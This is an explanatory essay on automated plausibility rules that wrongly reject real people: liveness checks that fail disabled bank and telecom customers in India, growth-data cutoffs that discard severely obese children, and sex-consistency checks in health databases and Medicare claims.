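The most detailed response is the Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for provisioning of telecom services to Persons with Disabilities (PwD)* (2025), issued on 31 July. Disabled customers may choose between paper and digital checks, and companies may not refuse them service because their disability prevented them from completing a check. Liveness detection "shall not be limited to eye blinking alone". A designated officer reviews applications that software has rejected and may approve them after recording the reasons. If sales staff have trouble enrolling a disabled customer, the company must update its system to prevent the same problem for customers with similar disabilities.

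The Reserve Bank of India amended its KYC direction on 14 August. It added the sentence "The liveness check shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs" and required officers to record their reasons for rejecting an application. A copy published by the accountants' institute ICAI includes a ban on rejecting anyone "without application of mind". The liveness sentence specifies the result banks must achieve but lets them choose the method. This avoids replacing the blink with another single movement, but it also leaves "liveness" undefined, which caused the original problem.

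On the same day, the central bank sent banks, lenders and payment companies a separate one-paragraph circular, *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), telling them to follow the judgment. The circular is now stamped "Withdrawn", with no reason given. The firms' duty to comply did not depend on the circular, since the Court's order came first.

It is less clear what has changed at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, the national identity system. The petitioners had complained that Aadhaar's biometric devices lacked spoken output for blind users. None of the 20 directions names the authority, although one requires firms to buy or design accessible devices. The Reserve Bank's amendment added Aadhaar face authentication to the methods banks may use. This could give customers with facial injuries another way to prove their identity,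 or it could be another camera check they cannot pass.

By January 2026, according to Che, the National Housing Bank was telling housing finance companies to comply too. But it is still unknown whether people who cannot blink can now pass the check. In November 2026, Che left open what would happen when they next opened the app.

The telecom companies' compliance reports will not settle it. They have had to file one every six months since January 2026, but the official form is a single sentence certifying that the company complies, with no space for numbers. The department did also ask for an audit of the process. The data for a better report should exist, because the same instructions added a customer's disability to the application form and the database. Companies could count how many disabled applicants their software rejected and how many of those rejections an officer reversed. (A later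 section explains how auditors can use such records.)

### A passport photo with open eyes

Another common rule requires the eyes to be open. In December 2016, Richard Lee, a 22-year-old engineering student who was born in Taiwan and grew up in New Zealand, tried to renew his New Zealand passport from Australia. Gizmodo Australia reported that the Department of Internal Affairs' online photo checker rejected his picture with the message "subject eyes are closed", although his eyes were open. He tried other pictures without success and then rang the department.

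Staff told him the problem was a shadow in his eyes and "uneven lighting", according to Newshub's *Passport blunder sees photo rejected for 'closed eyes'* (2016). He had new photographs taken, and the department accepted one. In Regan's report for Reuters, a spokesman said that up to 20% of photos submitted online were rejected for various reasons. The spokesman said closed eyes were the most common error, "and that was the generic error message sent in this case". Rappler reported that officials called the rejection a computer error, not discrimination.

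The rule is reasonable, since a passport photo should show the holder's eyes, but the software misjudged whether Lee's were open. The department blamed the lighting, while Gizmodo Australia pointed to the folds of skin at the inner corners of Lee's eyelids, which are common among people of East Asian descent. Both may have contributed. If the software requires a certain amount of visible eye, the same shadow could make it reject a narrower eye but accept a wider one. This is a guess, because the department did not explain how the software worked.

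The 20% figure cannot settle the matter. It includes photos that really were unsuitable, and it is not broken down by group.

Lee took it lightly ("It was a robot, no hard feelings") and got his passport. He was also able to phone a person who told him what to change. Going by the automated message alone, he would have looked for a picture with his eyes wider open, but the department said he needed better light.

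### People with facial differences

Some people have trouble with both kinds of eye rule. In late 2024, the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed adults with conditions such as scars, birthmarks and facial paralysis for *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*. One person with permanent swelling around an eye said passport photo booths and airport e-gates had told them to open their eyes. Another said photo booths never worked for them because one eye looked closed.

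The survey received 60 usable responses. Among people who had tried e-gates, 12% said the gates never worked for them and another 46% said they worked only occasionally or sometimes. Bank apps and similar secure apps never worked for 14% and always worked for only 21%. One person could not open an account because an app "would not approve that I was human". Another had a job offer that depended on a background check, but the identity apps did not accept their face as real.

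These figures do not measure how often liveness checks fail. The participants were volunteers, recruited mainly through social media, and there was no comparison group of people without facial differences, whom e-gates also sometimes reject. Participants often did not know whether the software had failed to detect a face, failed to match it or classified it as not live. Face Equality International saw signs that people whose faces move differently had more trouble, and suggested blink prompts as one possible reason, but it had too few responses to test this.

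In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security expert Schneier discusses a WIRED report in which people with facial differences describe similar trouble with public and financial services. He blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to reach.

Passive checks remove the need to blink, but they may still reject an unusual face. iProov's check, which uses coloured light, earned an industry certificate in 2024 with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory, as Che reports. The certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences. Face Equality International cites an estimate of 72 million such people worldwide, or about 0.9% of the population. If they made up the same share of the test group and the check wrongly rejected nobody else, an overall rate of 0.14% would mean it rejected about 16% of them. The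 real figure may be far lower, but the certificate does not rule out 16%.

### Would another route let in fraud?

The main objection to exceptions is that criminals look for the easiest way in. If a bank waives the blink for anyone who says they cannot do it, an impostor can say so too. Apple lets owners of its phones turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open, though it explains that this removes a safeguard. Apple can allow this because the owner has already unlocked the phone and mostly puts their own data at risk. A bank opening an account does not yet know who is in front of the camera, so it cannot leave the choice of safeguards to that person.

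This is a good argument against simply dropping the check, but a bank can replace the blink with something equally demanding. In the video call that Indian rules already allowed, a trained official asks questions that vary from one customer to the next. The telecom instructions require disabled customers to provide an additional official document, a disability certificate. An officer who overrides a rejection must record the reasons, so the company can review those decisions later. None of the Indian regulators has published fraud rates for the different routes, so there is no evidence yet on whether these alternatives are weaker than a blink or as strong.

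The certificate helps only people whom the state has recognized as disabled. Someone whose face is swollen after surgery may be unable to blink for a month and never qualify for a certificate. Face Equality International found that people who rated their facial difference as barely noticeable sometimes had problems too. A bank could let everyone use the alternative route, but that route would then have to withstand fraud without the certificate.

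An equally secure route may be much less convenient. Login.gov, the United States government's sign-in service, lets people prove their identity in person, which works well for those who can easily get to an office. Indian companies had told many blind customers to verify their identity in person too, but the petitioners pointed out that a firm that operates only online may have no office near the customer.

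## Growth records discarded as biologically implausible

Clinics and health surveys record the weight and height of millions of children, and some of the numbers are wrong. For example, someone writes 9.0 cm instead of 90 cm, or enters pounds as kilograms. Researchers who use the records later can't remeasure the children, so many apply a plausibility rule that discards extreme measurements as "biologically implausible values".

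### From kilograms to a z-score

A child's weight is hard to interpret without their age and sex, so researchers convert it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the median of a reference group. If boys of a certain age have a median weight of 20 kg and a standard deviation of 2.5 kg, a boy of 25 kg has a z-score of +2. Researchers do the same for height and for body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

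In a normal distribution, a z-score above +5 occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements. Typing errors are far more common, which is the reason for treating such a value as an error. In 1995, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed discarding weights with z-scores below −5 or above +5, heights below −5 or above +3, and weights for height below −4 or above +5. The upper height limit was bound to exclude some healthy children, since about one in 740 lies above +3 even in a normal distribution.

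A single bad entry can distort an average. A weight of 1,500 kg among 1,000 girls who average 60 kg raises the mean by 1.4 kg. The same entry has less effect on an estimate of how common obesity is, because one girl wrongly counted as obese adds only 0.1 percentage points.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency known as CDC, found that its growth charts of 2000 could not use the WHO limits directly. Those charts calculate a z-score as

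z = ((X/M)^L − 1) / (L × S)

where X is the child's measurement, M the median for that age and sex, S the spread relative to the median, and L a correction for skew. For the weight of 17-year-old girls, M is 55.18 kg, L is −1.838 and S is 0.1618. A girl who weighs 150 kg has a z-score of 2.83. If a typist adds a zero and makes her 1,500 kg, the z-score rises only to 3.36. Because L is negative, (X/M)^L shrinks towards zero as the weight grows, and no weight can score higher than that. A limit of +5 would never fire.

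CDC therefore added a modified z-score, which measures distance above the median in equal steps:

modified z = (X − M) / SDhigh

SDhigh = (M × (1 + 2LS)^(1/L) − M) / 2

SDhigh is half the distance between the median and the weight with an ordinary z-score of +2. (A matching formula covers values below the median.) For these girls it is 17.5 kg, so 1,500 kg now scores about 83 and the rule catches the mistake. But 150 kg scores 5.4, also over the limit, even though CDC had chosen it as an example of a weight that was "clearly overweight, but not an unreasonable weight". Under CDC's formula, the rule discards any weight above 142.7 kg for a girl of 17.

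### A boy of 154.8 kilograms

One 17-year-old boy in an American health survey was 189.4 cm tall and weighed 154.8 kg, for a BMI of 43.2. The CDC counts a BMI of 35 or more as severe obesity. His modified z-score for BMI was 4.5, within the old limit, but his z-score for weight was 5.5, which exceeded it. His waist measured 140 cm, at the 99th percentile for his age and sex, so the recorded weight was almost certainly right.

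A researcher who followed the 1995 advice would have set the teenager's weight to missing. Without a weight he has no BMI, so he would have dropped out of both the count of obese teenagers and the total.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 teenagers includes 200 who are obese, 60 of them severely. If the rule discards correct measurements for ten of the severely obese teenagers, the estimate for obesity falls from 20.0% to 19.2% (190 of 990). The estimate for severe obesity falls by about a sixth, from 6.0% to 5.1% (50 of 990). The proportional loss is larger for severe obesity because all ten discarded records came from that group.

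### Waists, arms and second visits

The boy appears in *Validity of the WHO cutoffs for biologically implausible values*, a 2015 test of the limits by Freedman, Lawman and colleagues. The study used data on 26,480 people aged 2 to 19 from NHANES, a national survey in which staff measure participants in person. The survey's scales send each weight straight to the database, and the software applies its own plausibility rule by prompting the recorder to verify unusual values while the child is still in the room.

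The WHO limits flagged 277 participants (0.9%), nearly all for very high values. Freedman and colleagues reasoned that if these values were errors, the children's other measurements would be scattered across the normal range. Instead, of 186 children flagged for high weight or BMI, all but one had both a waist and an upper arm above the 95th percentile. The evidence for very tall children was weaker. Of 63 with a leg measurement, 47 had legs at or above the 95th percentile, but one had legs slightly shorter than the median.

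The rule probably caught at least one real error. A four-year-old girl had a recorded height of 135 cm and a BMI of 8.0. Those figures imply a weight of about 14.6 kg, which is normal for her age, so the height was probably wrong.

The BMI limit also missed most of the records that looked most suspicious. Freedman and colleagues listed the 100 participants whose BMI disagreed most with their waist measurement, and only five had a BMI above the limit. UNICEF's *Outliers and biologically-implausible values in population-based anthropometric surveys* (2026) similarly reports simulations in which most errors fell within the ordinary range.

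The rule was also outdated. CDC's reference data for children aged six and over date from 1963 to 1980, and obesity in that age group has more than tripled since the early 1970s. In the survey, BMIs above the limit were about 12,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts.

Discarding the flagged children lowered the estimated share of children who were obese from 16.0% to 15.5%. The rule flagged 1.9% of black children and 0.6% of white children, so the estimate for black children fell further, from 20.3% to 19.0%. Among black boys it fell from 18.3% to 16.6%. Freedman and colleagues did not report severe obesity separately, but most of the obese children discarded must have been severely obese, since the flagged children were among the heaviest.

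NHANES measures children carefully and so contains few errors, which means it can't be used to estimate the rule's precision in ordinary clinic records. Freedman and colleagues cite a study that gives a closer estimate, by Lo and others, of 43,000 children aged three to five. After excluding 33 children with extreme heights or very low values, Lo's team found that only 14 of 237 flagged values were errors, a precision of 6%. Even if the values for all 33 excluded children were errors too, the precision would be no more than about 20%.

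Repeat visits are another way to check whether flagged values are errors, because a typing error seldom happens twice to the same child. Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence and validity of high, biologically implausible values*, examined records of 8.8 million low-income American children aged two to four. The limits flagged 2.7% of the measurements, 95% of them for being very high. Among the 3.6 million children examined more than once, most of those flagged for a high weight or BMI at the first visit were flagged again at the second, with odds ratios above 250. If 0.5% of the other children were flagged at the second visit, an odds ratio of 250 would mean that about 56% of the previously flagged children were flagged again.

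Similar extreme weights at several visits don't prove that the records are correct, since a wrong date of birth could make a child look too heavy for their age every time. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the repeated extreme values. Freedman and colleagues estimated that excluding values outside the plausibility limits lowered the measured prevalence of obesity by about one percentage point.

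### New limits and old ones

In 2016, CDC raised its upper limits from +5 to +8 for weight and BMI and from +3 to +4 for height, but left the lower limits unchanged. The weight limit for the 17-year-old girl rose from 142.7 kg to about 195 kg, so she and the boy would now both stay in the data.

| Measure | WHO 1995 | CDC since 2016 | WHO 2006 standards | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height for age | −5 to +3 | −5 to +4 | −6 to +6 | −3 to +3 |
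| Weight for age | −5 to +5 | −5 to +8 | −6 to +5 | −3 to +3 |
| Weight for height | −4 to +5 | −4 to +8 | −5 to +5 | −3 to +3 |
| BMI for age | None | −4 to +8 | −5 to +5 | None |

The columns use different reference charts, so +5 does not correspond to the same weight in each. SMART, a nutrition survey method that many aid agencies and governments use, measures from the survey average instead of the reference median.

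The new CDC limits roughly match the largest values in NHANES, but a single limit does not suit every age. The highest modified z-score for BMI was 5.8 among ten-year-olds and 11.2 among four-year-olds. One three-year-old girl weighed 37.3 kg and scored about 10 on both weight and BMI. The new rule would still flag her, although her waist was also large, at the 99th percentile. CDC now reports that many children in large sets of health records score between 10 and 12 at successive examinations. It tells users that an extreme value "is not necessarily incorrect" and suggests checking it against the child's other measurements.

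Many researchers have continued to discard these values. *A Comprehensive Overview of the Physical Health*, which describes a large American study of adolescents, used the newer limits and excluded 23 children with very low BMIs and five with very high ones. *Prevalence of Obesity Among Elementary School Children in Cyprus* left out BMI scores beyond ±5 on the WHO scale. *Variations in Children’s screen time behaviors by weight status* did the same on the CDC's scale, but parents had reported the weights and heights, so errors were more likely. The older *Severe Obesity Among Children in New York City* studied the heaviest children, yet it excluded every pupil with any measurement outside the 1995 limits.

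Discarding values can also affect later growth references. *New growth charts for children and adolescents in Catalonia, Spain* based its charts on clinic records after removing weights and BMIs above +5. Removing these values would hardly change the median, but it may make the top of the chart slightly too low.

SMART's narrow limits can discard more true values. Its designers reasoned that in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, limits of ±3 around the survey's average exclude only 0.3% of true values. Real surveys usually vary more than that, and with a standard deviation of 1.2 the loss is 1.2%. UNICEF also warns about places where many children are thin and some are overweight. If the average weight-for-height score is −1, SMART's upper limit falls at +2, where overweight begins, so the cleaned survey would contain no overweight children. The cleaned data would also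 look tidier, which UNICEF notes users may mistake for better quality.

No method for flagging implausible measurements has yet proved best. Nobody knows how often each one excludes children born early and children with disabilities, and UNICEF is asking researchers to measure this. The WHO standards are based on healthy children born at term. The problem may also grow as data entry improves, because electronic forms already stop many gross errors and a larger share of the remaining extreme values will be real.

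### Comparing a child with their own history

*New approach for the identification of implausible values and outliers* explains that a single measurement can be checked against little except a fixed limit. A series of measurements also shows how that child grows. For example, if a girl's weight scores at four visits are 6.8, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.0, a limit of +5 discards them all, even though they are consistent. If a boy's scores are 0.2, 0.3, 3.9 and 0.4, the same limit keeps them all, although the third is probably a mistake. Comparing each score with the child's others would keep all of the girl's scores and flag the boy's third.

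growthcleanr, a free program for cleaning health records, works this way. It compares each measurement with a weighted average of the same child's other measurements, in which those closest in time count most. It also looks for several specific faults, which *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a genetic study of childhood BMI, lists:

- pounds entered as kilograms, or a height entered as a weight
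- a value copied forward from an earlier visit
- several values on one day
- a fall in height of more than 3 cm

Fixed limits remain, but they are very wide. In the November 2026 version of *growthcleanr*, described by Daymont, Grundmeier and colleagues (2026), the upper limit for weight is +22 on the program's own scale. The program leaves the data unchanged and adds a column that marks each value "Include" or gives a reason for excluding it, so researchers can review the flagged values and disagree.

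The program's validation paper, *Automated identification of implausible values in growth data* (2017), compared its decisions with those of physicians. The program flagged 97% of the values that physicians judged implausible and accepted 90% of those they judged plausible. It also detected 95% of simulated errors in weight and 98% of those in height.

A 90% pass rate means a false-flag rate of 10%, by the physicians' judgement. In a file where 3% of values are wrong, those two rates would give a precision of only 23%. The real figure may be better, because most values in an ordinary file are easy to judge. Physicians may also share the assumptions about growth built into the program, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence of its accuracy for children with rare conditions.

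The program is built only to flag measurements, but it can lead to many deletions when users do not review what it flags. The genetic study discarded every flagged measurement, between 4.2% and 16% of the total in each group of participants. Some of these were flagged as duplicates or copied values, which is unrelated to the child's body, so the percentages are not directly comparable to the 0.9% of children that the WHO limits flagged in NHANES.

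### Children whose history looks like an error

Children who seldom see a doctor benefit least from this method. One or two visits are too few to show a trajectory, so growthcleanr compares the child's weight score with their height score, and a child who is very heavy for their height can again look inconsistent. Some studies exclude children with so few measurements. *Weight trajectories and obesity remission among school-aged children* kept only those with at least three valid measurements over six months or more.

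Real, rapid changes are also hard to distinguish from errors. A teenager may lose a great deal of weight through illness or treatment, and the first low value will be inconsistent with all the earlier ones. Later visits can confirm the change, but if it occurs at the last visit, or if the visits are far apart, nothing else in the record confirms it. This matters especially in a study of how children recover from obesity. Height can also fall by more than 3 cm after a leg amputation or when a spinal curve worsens quickly.

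False flags can lead to further exclusions. If growthcleanr counts at least two errors in a child's weights, and they make up more than half of the weights it can assess, it excludes the remaining weights as well. A child with five weights, three of them wrongly flagged, loses all five. This is sensible when a record mixes two patients, but it discards valid weights when a child's weight really does swing. Earlier versions could also discard the child's heights, but the current one no longer does.

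Daymont and colleagues have built other exceptions into the program. It estimates a corrected age for children whose early measurements suggest premature birth. It keeps some repeated values that might be copies, and allows a larger gap from the expected score after age 13, when many children have nearly stopped growing. It also marks values that could come from confusing metric and imperial units, but only for information, because real values from children with severe obesity or extreme prematurity can look the same.

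Growth data from children with genetic disorders show why someone should review what filters exclude. *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* reports an effort to make growth charts for these children. Its research team cleaned the heights with growthcleanr and then with a statistical growth model that removed values far from its predictions. When the team reviewed the removed values, they found three patients whose heights were extreme but real. Two had Marfan syndrome, which often makes people very tall, and one had Prader-Willi syndrome, which often makes them short. The team put all three back because the charts would otherwise have left out some of the growth they were meant to describe.

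### Cleaned records and medical AI

None of these studies measures how cleaning records this way affects medical AI systems trained or tested on them. A model trained without data on severely obese children would probably have to extrapolate to them later, and a test set without them probably wouldn't show how accurate those extrapolations are. The "reasonable" subset similarly hides a detector's performance on half-hidden pedestrians.

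*Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a recent machine-learning study, was more careful about discarding records. Of the 4,408 children in its data, 20 had a BMI below 11 or above 35, which the research team classed as implausible. The team kept these children in the main analysis and removed them only in a second run, to check whether the results depended on them. The upper limit is strange, because CDC's definition of severe obesity for older teenagers begins at a BMI of 35.

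Running a model with and without the flagged children is easy and shows whether they affect the overall result, but it doesn't test whether the model works for those children.

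## Medical records and claims rejected as inconsistent with sex

A common plausibility check on medical records compares a diagnosis or procedure with the patient's recorded sex. Under this rule, a diagnosis or procedure that involves the cervix should belong to a patient recorded as female, and one that involves the prostate to a patient recorded as male. Research databases and insurers' payment software both use this check.

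Checking that a record is consistent with the patient's sex can catch dangerous mistakes. If a clerk files a man's prostate biopsy in a woman's chart, his doctor may never see the result, and the mismatch may be the only sign of the error. But the check misses many similar mix-ups, such as a biopsy filed in another man's chart or a misfiled knee X-ray, which could belong to a patient of either sex.

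The rule also fires on correct records:

| Source of the mismatch | Example | Which entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Staff record a newborn boy's circumcision in his mother's chart | The procedure |
| Transgender patient | A man who has a cervix, and whose recorded sex is male, has cervical screening | Neither |
| Intersex variation | A surgeon removes the uterus of a man who was born with one | Neither |

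The last example is rare but well documented. In persistent Müllerian duct syndrome, a boy with typically male external anatomy also has a uterus, which surgeons often discover by chance during a hernia operation.

### The check in research databases

Researchers often classify such checks by conformance, completeness and plausibility, the three categories in a framework that Kahn and colleagues published in 2016. Conformance means that an entry has the required form. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors* gives the example of a zip code field, which should contain numbers and not text. Completeness means that the entry is present, and plausibility means that its value is believable. In a cervical screening record, a sex field containing "7" would fail conformance, an empty one would fail completeness, and one containing "male" would fail plausibility.

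The same study, which applied the framework to juvenile justice records, says researchers compare entries within one database because administrative records seldom have an outside standard to check against. A sex check can therefore show only that two entries disagree.

The framework sorts problems and lets the user decide how to respond. In *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance*, a study of nursing homes, the researchers deleted implausible values before using the data.

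OHDSI, an international network of health researchers, includes a sex check in its Data Quality Dashboard. The dashboard tests databases that institutions have converted to a shared format, so that researchers can run the same study on many of them. Blacketer (2026), in *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them*, describes 20 types of check, which expand into more than 3,300 individual ones. The sex check has four versions, for male and female conditions and for male and female procedures. Each calculates

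failure rate = sex-specific records whose patient has an implausible sex / all records with that sex-specific code

A code here includes all the narrower codes under it. By default, the check fails if the rate of failed records reaches 5%. Users can change this threshold, which Blacketer explains as the percentage of failed records a user is willing to accept.

This kind of check works well for finding faults that affect many records at once. In a forum post, *Plausible gender checks and ICD-9 > SNOMED mappings*, a user reported that records of inflammatory disorders of the male genital organs had failed the check. Most of these records originally had an older code for inflammation of the cervix, vagina and vulva, and the conversion to the shared format had apparently put them in the male category. The patients' recorded sex and original diagnoses may have been correct. Automatically changing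 their recorded sex to match the converted diagnosis would have listed a large group of women as men.

The threshold works less well for individuals. Suppose a database holds 40,000 records of female-only procedures, of which 120 belong to transgender men recorded as male and 80 are misfiled (invented figures). The failure rate is 0.5%, so the check passes and nobody has a reason to look at either group. At a small clinic for transgender patients, 300 of 1,000 such records might belong to transgender men recorded as male. The failure rate would be at least 30%, so the check would fail even if every record were correct.

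### What happens to the people behind a mismatch

OHDSI gives three possible explanations for a failure: the recorded sex is wrong, the code is wrong, or the person changed gender and the code was plausible at the time. It tells the people who convert the data to fix translation errors and document any remaining mismatches. It advises researchers to exclude anyone with an implausible sex unless the data provider confirms gender reassignment and the analysis does not rely on sex at birth.

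This advice excludes the whole patient, not just the mismatched entry. It would remove a mother from an asthma study because her chart contains her son's circumcision. It would also remove the man born with a uterus, because the exception mentions only gender reassignment. Researchers working with anonymized records may also find it hard to get any patient's case confirmed.

The shared format's sex field is supposed to contain sex at birth, which would prevent some false flags, such as one on a transgender man's cervical screening. But a hospital may have only a patient's current legal sex to pass on. Recording sex at birth can also create mismatches, for instance when a transgender woman recorded as male has treatment for a surgically constructed vagina.

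Checks for sex mismatches can also flag people recorded as neither male nor female. For a female-only code, the query that OHDSI supplies for listing mismatches selects every patient whose recorded sex is anything other than female, including "unknown." If a hospital enters "unknown" for an intersex patient, that patient will appear on the list for any sex-specific code, male or female.

These exclusions can affect medical AI, because developers train prediction models on databases of this kind. If a team first follows OHDSI's advice, the data used to train and test a model of cervical cancer risk may include no patients who are recorded as male and have a cervix. Even if the team keeps these patients, a model that uses recorded sex as an input can still learn that patients recorded as male hardly ever get cervical cancer, because there are only a handful of such cases among millions. How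 much accuracy such models lose for these patients is unknown.

### Denied claims and Medicare's override codes

Insurers usually apply the rule to one claim at a time, and a mismatch can block payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. CMS calls these checks "edits", but they reject claims, unlike the Census Bureau's edits, which rewrote records.

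In its *Instructions Regarding Processing Claims Rejecting for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2009), CMS acknowledged that its sex edits were causing "inappropriate denials" for transgender and intersex patients. It referred to a growing number of denied claims but did not count them or estimate what share contained real mistakes, so the instructions don't show how precise the edits were.

From April 2010, CMS let providers override the edits. Hospitals and other institutions could add condition code 45 to an outpatient claim, and physicians could add the two-letter modifier KX to the line for a sex-specific service. The trade publisher DecisionHealth explains that KX overrides conflicts between the patient's sex and either a diagnosis or a procedure.

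Code 45 switches off the check for the whole claim, so a mistyped prostate code on another line would also get through. KX switches it off for only one line, which is closer to McCarthy's "aspects".

KX also reveals less about the patient than code 45 does. Its official meaning is "Requirements specified in the medical policy have been met", and AAPC, an association of medical coders, says providers also use it for other purposes, such as extra dialysis sessions. Anyone who handles a claim with code 45 can infer something about the patient's body or identity.

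Inpatient claims took longer to fix. CMS included them in an earlier version of the instructions, issued in October 2009, but withdrew that part because the inpatient software could not make the change. In April 2010, CMS's *Instructions Regarding the Processing of Inpatient Claims for Gender/Procedure Conflict* (2010) ordered changes to the system after contractors wrongly returned claims to hospitals.

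Code 45 was originally titled "Ambiguous Gender Category", and its definition gave transgender and intersex people as examples. The committee that maintains the codes renamed it "Gender Incongruence" on 1 July 2023, according to *Gender-Specific Services* (2023), a newsletter from the billing company XIFIN. The new definition refers to a "marked and persistent incongruence between an individual's experienced gender and sex at birth".

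This describes many transgender patients more accurately, but it no longer fits an intersex man who was recorded as male at birth and has always regarded himself as male. Some insurers' guidance is broader. University of Utah Health Plans, for example, includes patients with ambiguous genitalia among those who may need an override, though the man born with a uterus might not fit that description either.

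### One claim for cervical screening

Suppose a 40-year-old transgender man has cervical screening at a hospital clinic. His insurer lists him as male and follows the procedure in *Gender-specific services and condition code 45*, guidance for providers that the insurer Priority Health last updated in June 2025.

1. The clinic submits a claim with the diagnosis code Z12.4, which means screening for cancer of the cervix.
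2. The insurer's software treats the code as female-only, finds "male" in the membership record, and denies the claim automatically.
3. A billing clerk at the clinic checks whether someone mistyped the code or opened the wrong patient's chart. If so, the clerk corrects the mistake and does not use an override.
4. If the record is right, the clerk resubmits the claim with condition code 45.
5. The software skips the sex check and processes the claim as usual. The insurer may still refuse it for some other reason.

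A clinic that knows the patient can avoid the denial by adding the override code to its first claim. But if the physician and the laboratory bill separately, each may need its own override. The laboratory then has to know that the mismatch is not an error before it can be paid for examining a slide.

An insurer could use the third step to estimate how accurate the rule is, by counting how many denied claims clinics resubmit with a corrected code or sex and how many with an override. Claims that are never resubmitted are harder to interpret, because the clinic may have found a mistake, given up or billed the patient.

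The sex recorded for a patient can lead an insurer to deny a claim after a test, and it can also prevent the test from being offered. England's cervical screening programme has used the sex in family doctors' records to decide whom to invite, so a transgender man registered as male has had to ask for screening himself. A patient who goes untested for this reason would not appear in an insurer's count of denied claims, because no claim is filed.

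### Which rules apply in late 2026

Medicare has since dropped the sex check from its hospital claims software. CMS discontinued both outpatient edits, one for diagnoses and one for procedures, from 1 April 2024, according to its *April 2024 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 25.1* (2024). The codes removed from the sex-specific lists take up 63 of the 113 pages in the summary of data changes, including 45 pages of female-only diagnoses.

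The inpatient edit ended on 1 October 2024, according to CMS's *Updates to the Publication 100-04 Claims Processing Manual* (2024), and contractors may no longer apply it, regardless of the date of care. CMS also deleted the manual's section on overrides. That section had covered physicians' claims too, but the update's summary does not mention whether the checks on those claims have ended.

Now that CMS has dropped its check on patients' sex, an uncorrected mistake may affect what Medicare pays, because the program that assigns each hospital stay to a payment group uses the patient's sex and assumes it is accurate. CMS kept a similar check on age, which requires patients with maternity diagnoses to be between 9 and 64, although a few women over 64 have given birth after fertility treatment.

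CMS has not restored the sex edits. Its *July 2026 Integrated Outpatient Code Editor (I/OCE) Specifications Version 27.2* (2026) lists no change that would restore them for outpatients, and *ICD-10-CM coding rules*, a reference page from the software vendor RapidClaims, still describes the inpatient edit as deactivated.

Other insurers kept the check. Priority Health's page covers its commercial, Medicare and Medicaid plans (Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes). It cites the 2009 Medicare instructions to justify using code 45, although CMS had already removed them from its manual.

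State Medicaid programs adopted the overrides at different times. XIFIN's *Medicaid Colorado* (2022) reports that Colorado's program had to reprocess such claims until June 2022, when it began accepting both codes. Illinois HFS, the state's Medicaid agency, told providers to use code 45 starting in September 2024, five months after Medicare ended its outpatient edits. The agency wanted to avoid conflicts between claims and its own database after a new state law let people change the gender on their birth certificate by signing a statement.

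How far federal law restricts these checks is disputed. *Transgender Related Services*, a 2022 policy from the Medicaid plan Louisiana Healthcare Connections, cites a federal ban on automatically rejecting sex-specific services because they don't match the patient's recorded gender. Federal rules on gender identity in health care have changed repeatedly since 2016, and states have challenged them in court, so the policy may not reflect current law.

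In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which directs federal agencies to recognize two sexes and treat them as unchangeable. That March, CMS reissued a 2016 document to remove the word "Gender" from its background section, according to an agency notice reproduced by AAPC. Supporters argue that medicine and public records need a stable, biological definition of sex. Opponents argue that the order denies transgender people recognition and can expose their history to strangers.

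Whichever definition of sex is right, the check will misfire if databases use different ones. A transgender man who changes his birth certificate in Illinois could be male in a state record and female in a federal one, so a claim that matches one record would conflict with the other.

### Recording organs separately from sex

The sex check uses a patient's recorded sex as a proxy for which organs they have. An organ inventory is a part of the medical record that lists the organs themselves, such as a cervix, prostate or ovaries, and notes any that surgeons have removed or constructed. The rule for cervical screening then requires that the patient have a cervix, whatever their legal sex.

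| Case | Sex check | Organ check |
|---|---|---|
| A transgender man recorded as male has cervical screening | Fires | Passes |
| A surgeon removes the uterus of a man born with one | Fires | Passes once someone has recorded the uterus |
| A clinic screens a woman whose cervix a surgeon has removed | Passes | Fires |
| A clerk files a man's prostate result in a woman's chart | Fires | Fires |
| A clerk files a man's prostate result in another man's chart | Passes | Passes, if both have a prostate |

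An accurate inventory of each patient's organs would also help many people who are not transgender or intersex. Hysterectomy is a common operation that usually removes the cervix, so the inventory could spare many women reminders for cervical screening they no longer need. Some women still need similar tests after cancer surgery, so staff must also be able to override the rule that stops these reminders.

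Somebody has to ask patients the questions for an organ inventory and update the answers after every relevant operation, including those at other hospitals. An outdated entry could stop reminders for someone who still needs screening. A clinic can save time by filling in the organs usual for a patient's sex and asking the patient to correct them, but a man who doesn't know he has a uterus until a surgeon finds it by chance can't correct his entry beforehand. The inventory also does little for billing currently, because Medicare's hospital claims record sex only as male, female or unknown and don't include a list of organs for the insurer to check.

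Turning the rejection into a warning is easier. The software would show the mismatch to whoever enters the code, ideally while the patient is still there, much as the NHANES software prompts staff to verify an unusual weight. Staff could then fix a misfiled chart before it does harm, whereas a billing denial comes weeks later, too late to prevent it. If they confirm the entry, the system could store the confirmation so that the same patient does not trigger the warning at every visit.

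The drawback of warnings is that people stop reading them when they see too many. OHDSI's dashboard developers decided against a separate warning level for this reason. A warning about a sex mismatch would compete for attention with warnings about allergies and drug doses, which usually matter more.

Many patients may object to an organ inventory because it records intimate details that receptionists, insurers and other hospitals may be able to see. Asking only transgender patients singles them out, but if everyone is asked, people will reasonably wonder why an eye clinic, for example, needs to know. Hospitals can limit who sees these details by restricting the inventory to clinical staff and showing everyone else only the result, such as "due for cervical screening". A stored confirmation can also protect privacy if, like KX, it records that someone has checked the mismatch without giving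 the reason for it.

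## How to audit a specification of what is normal

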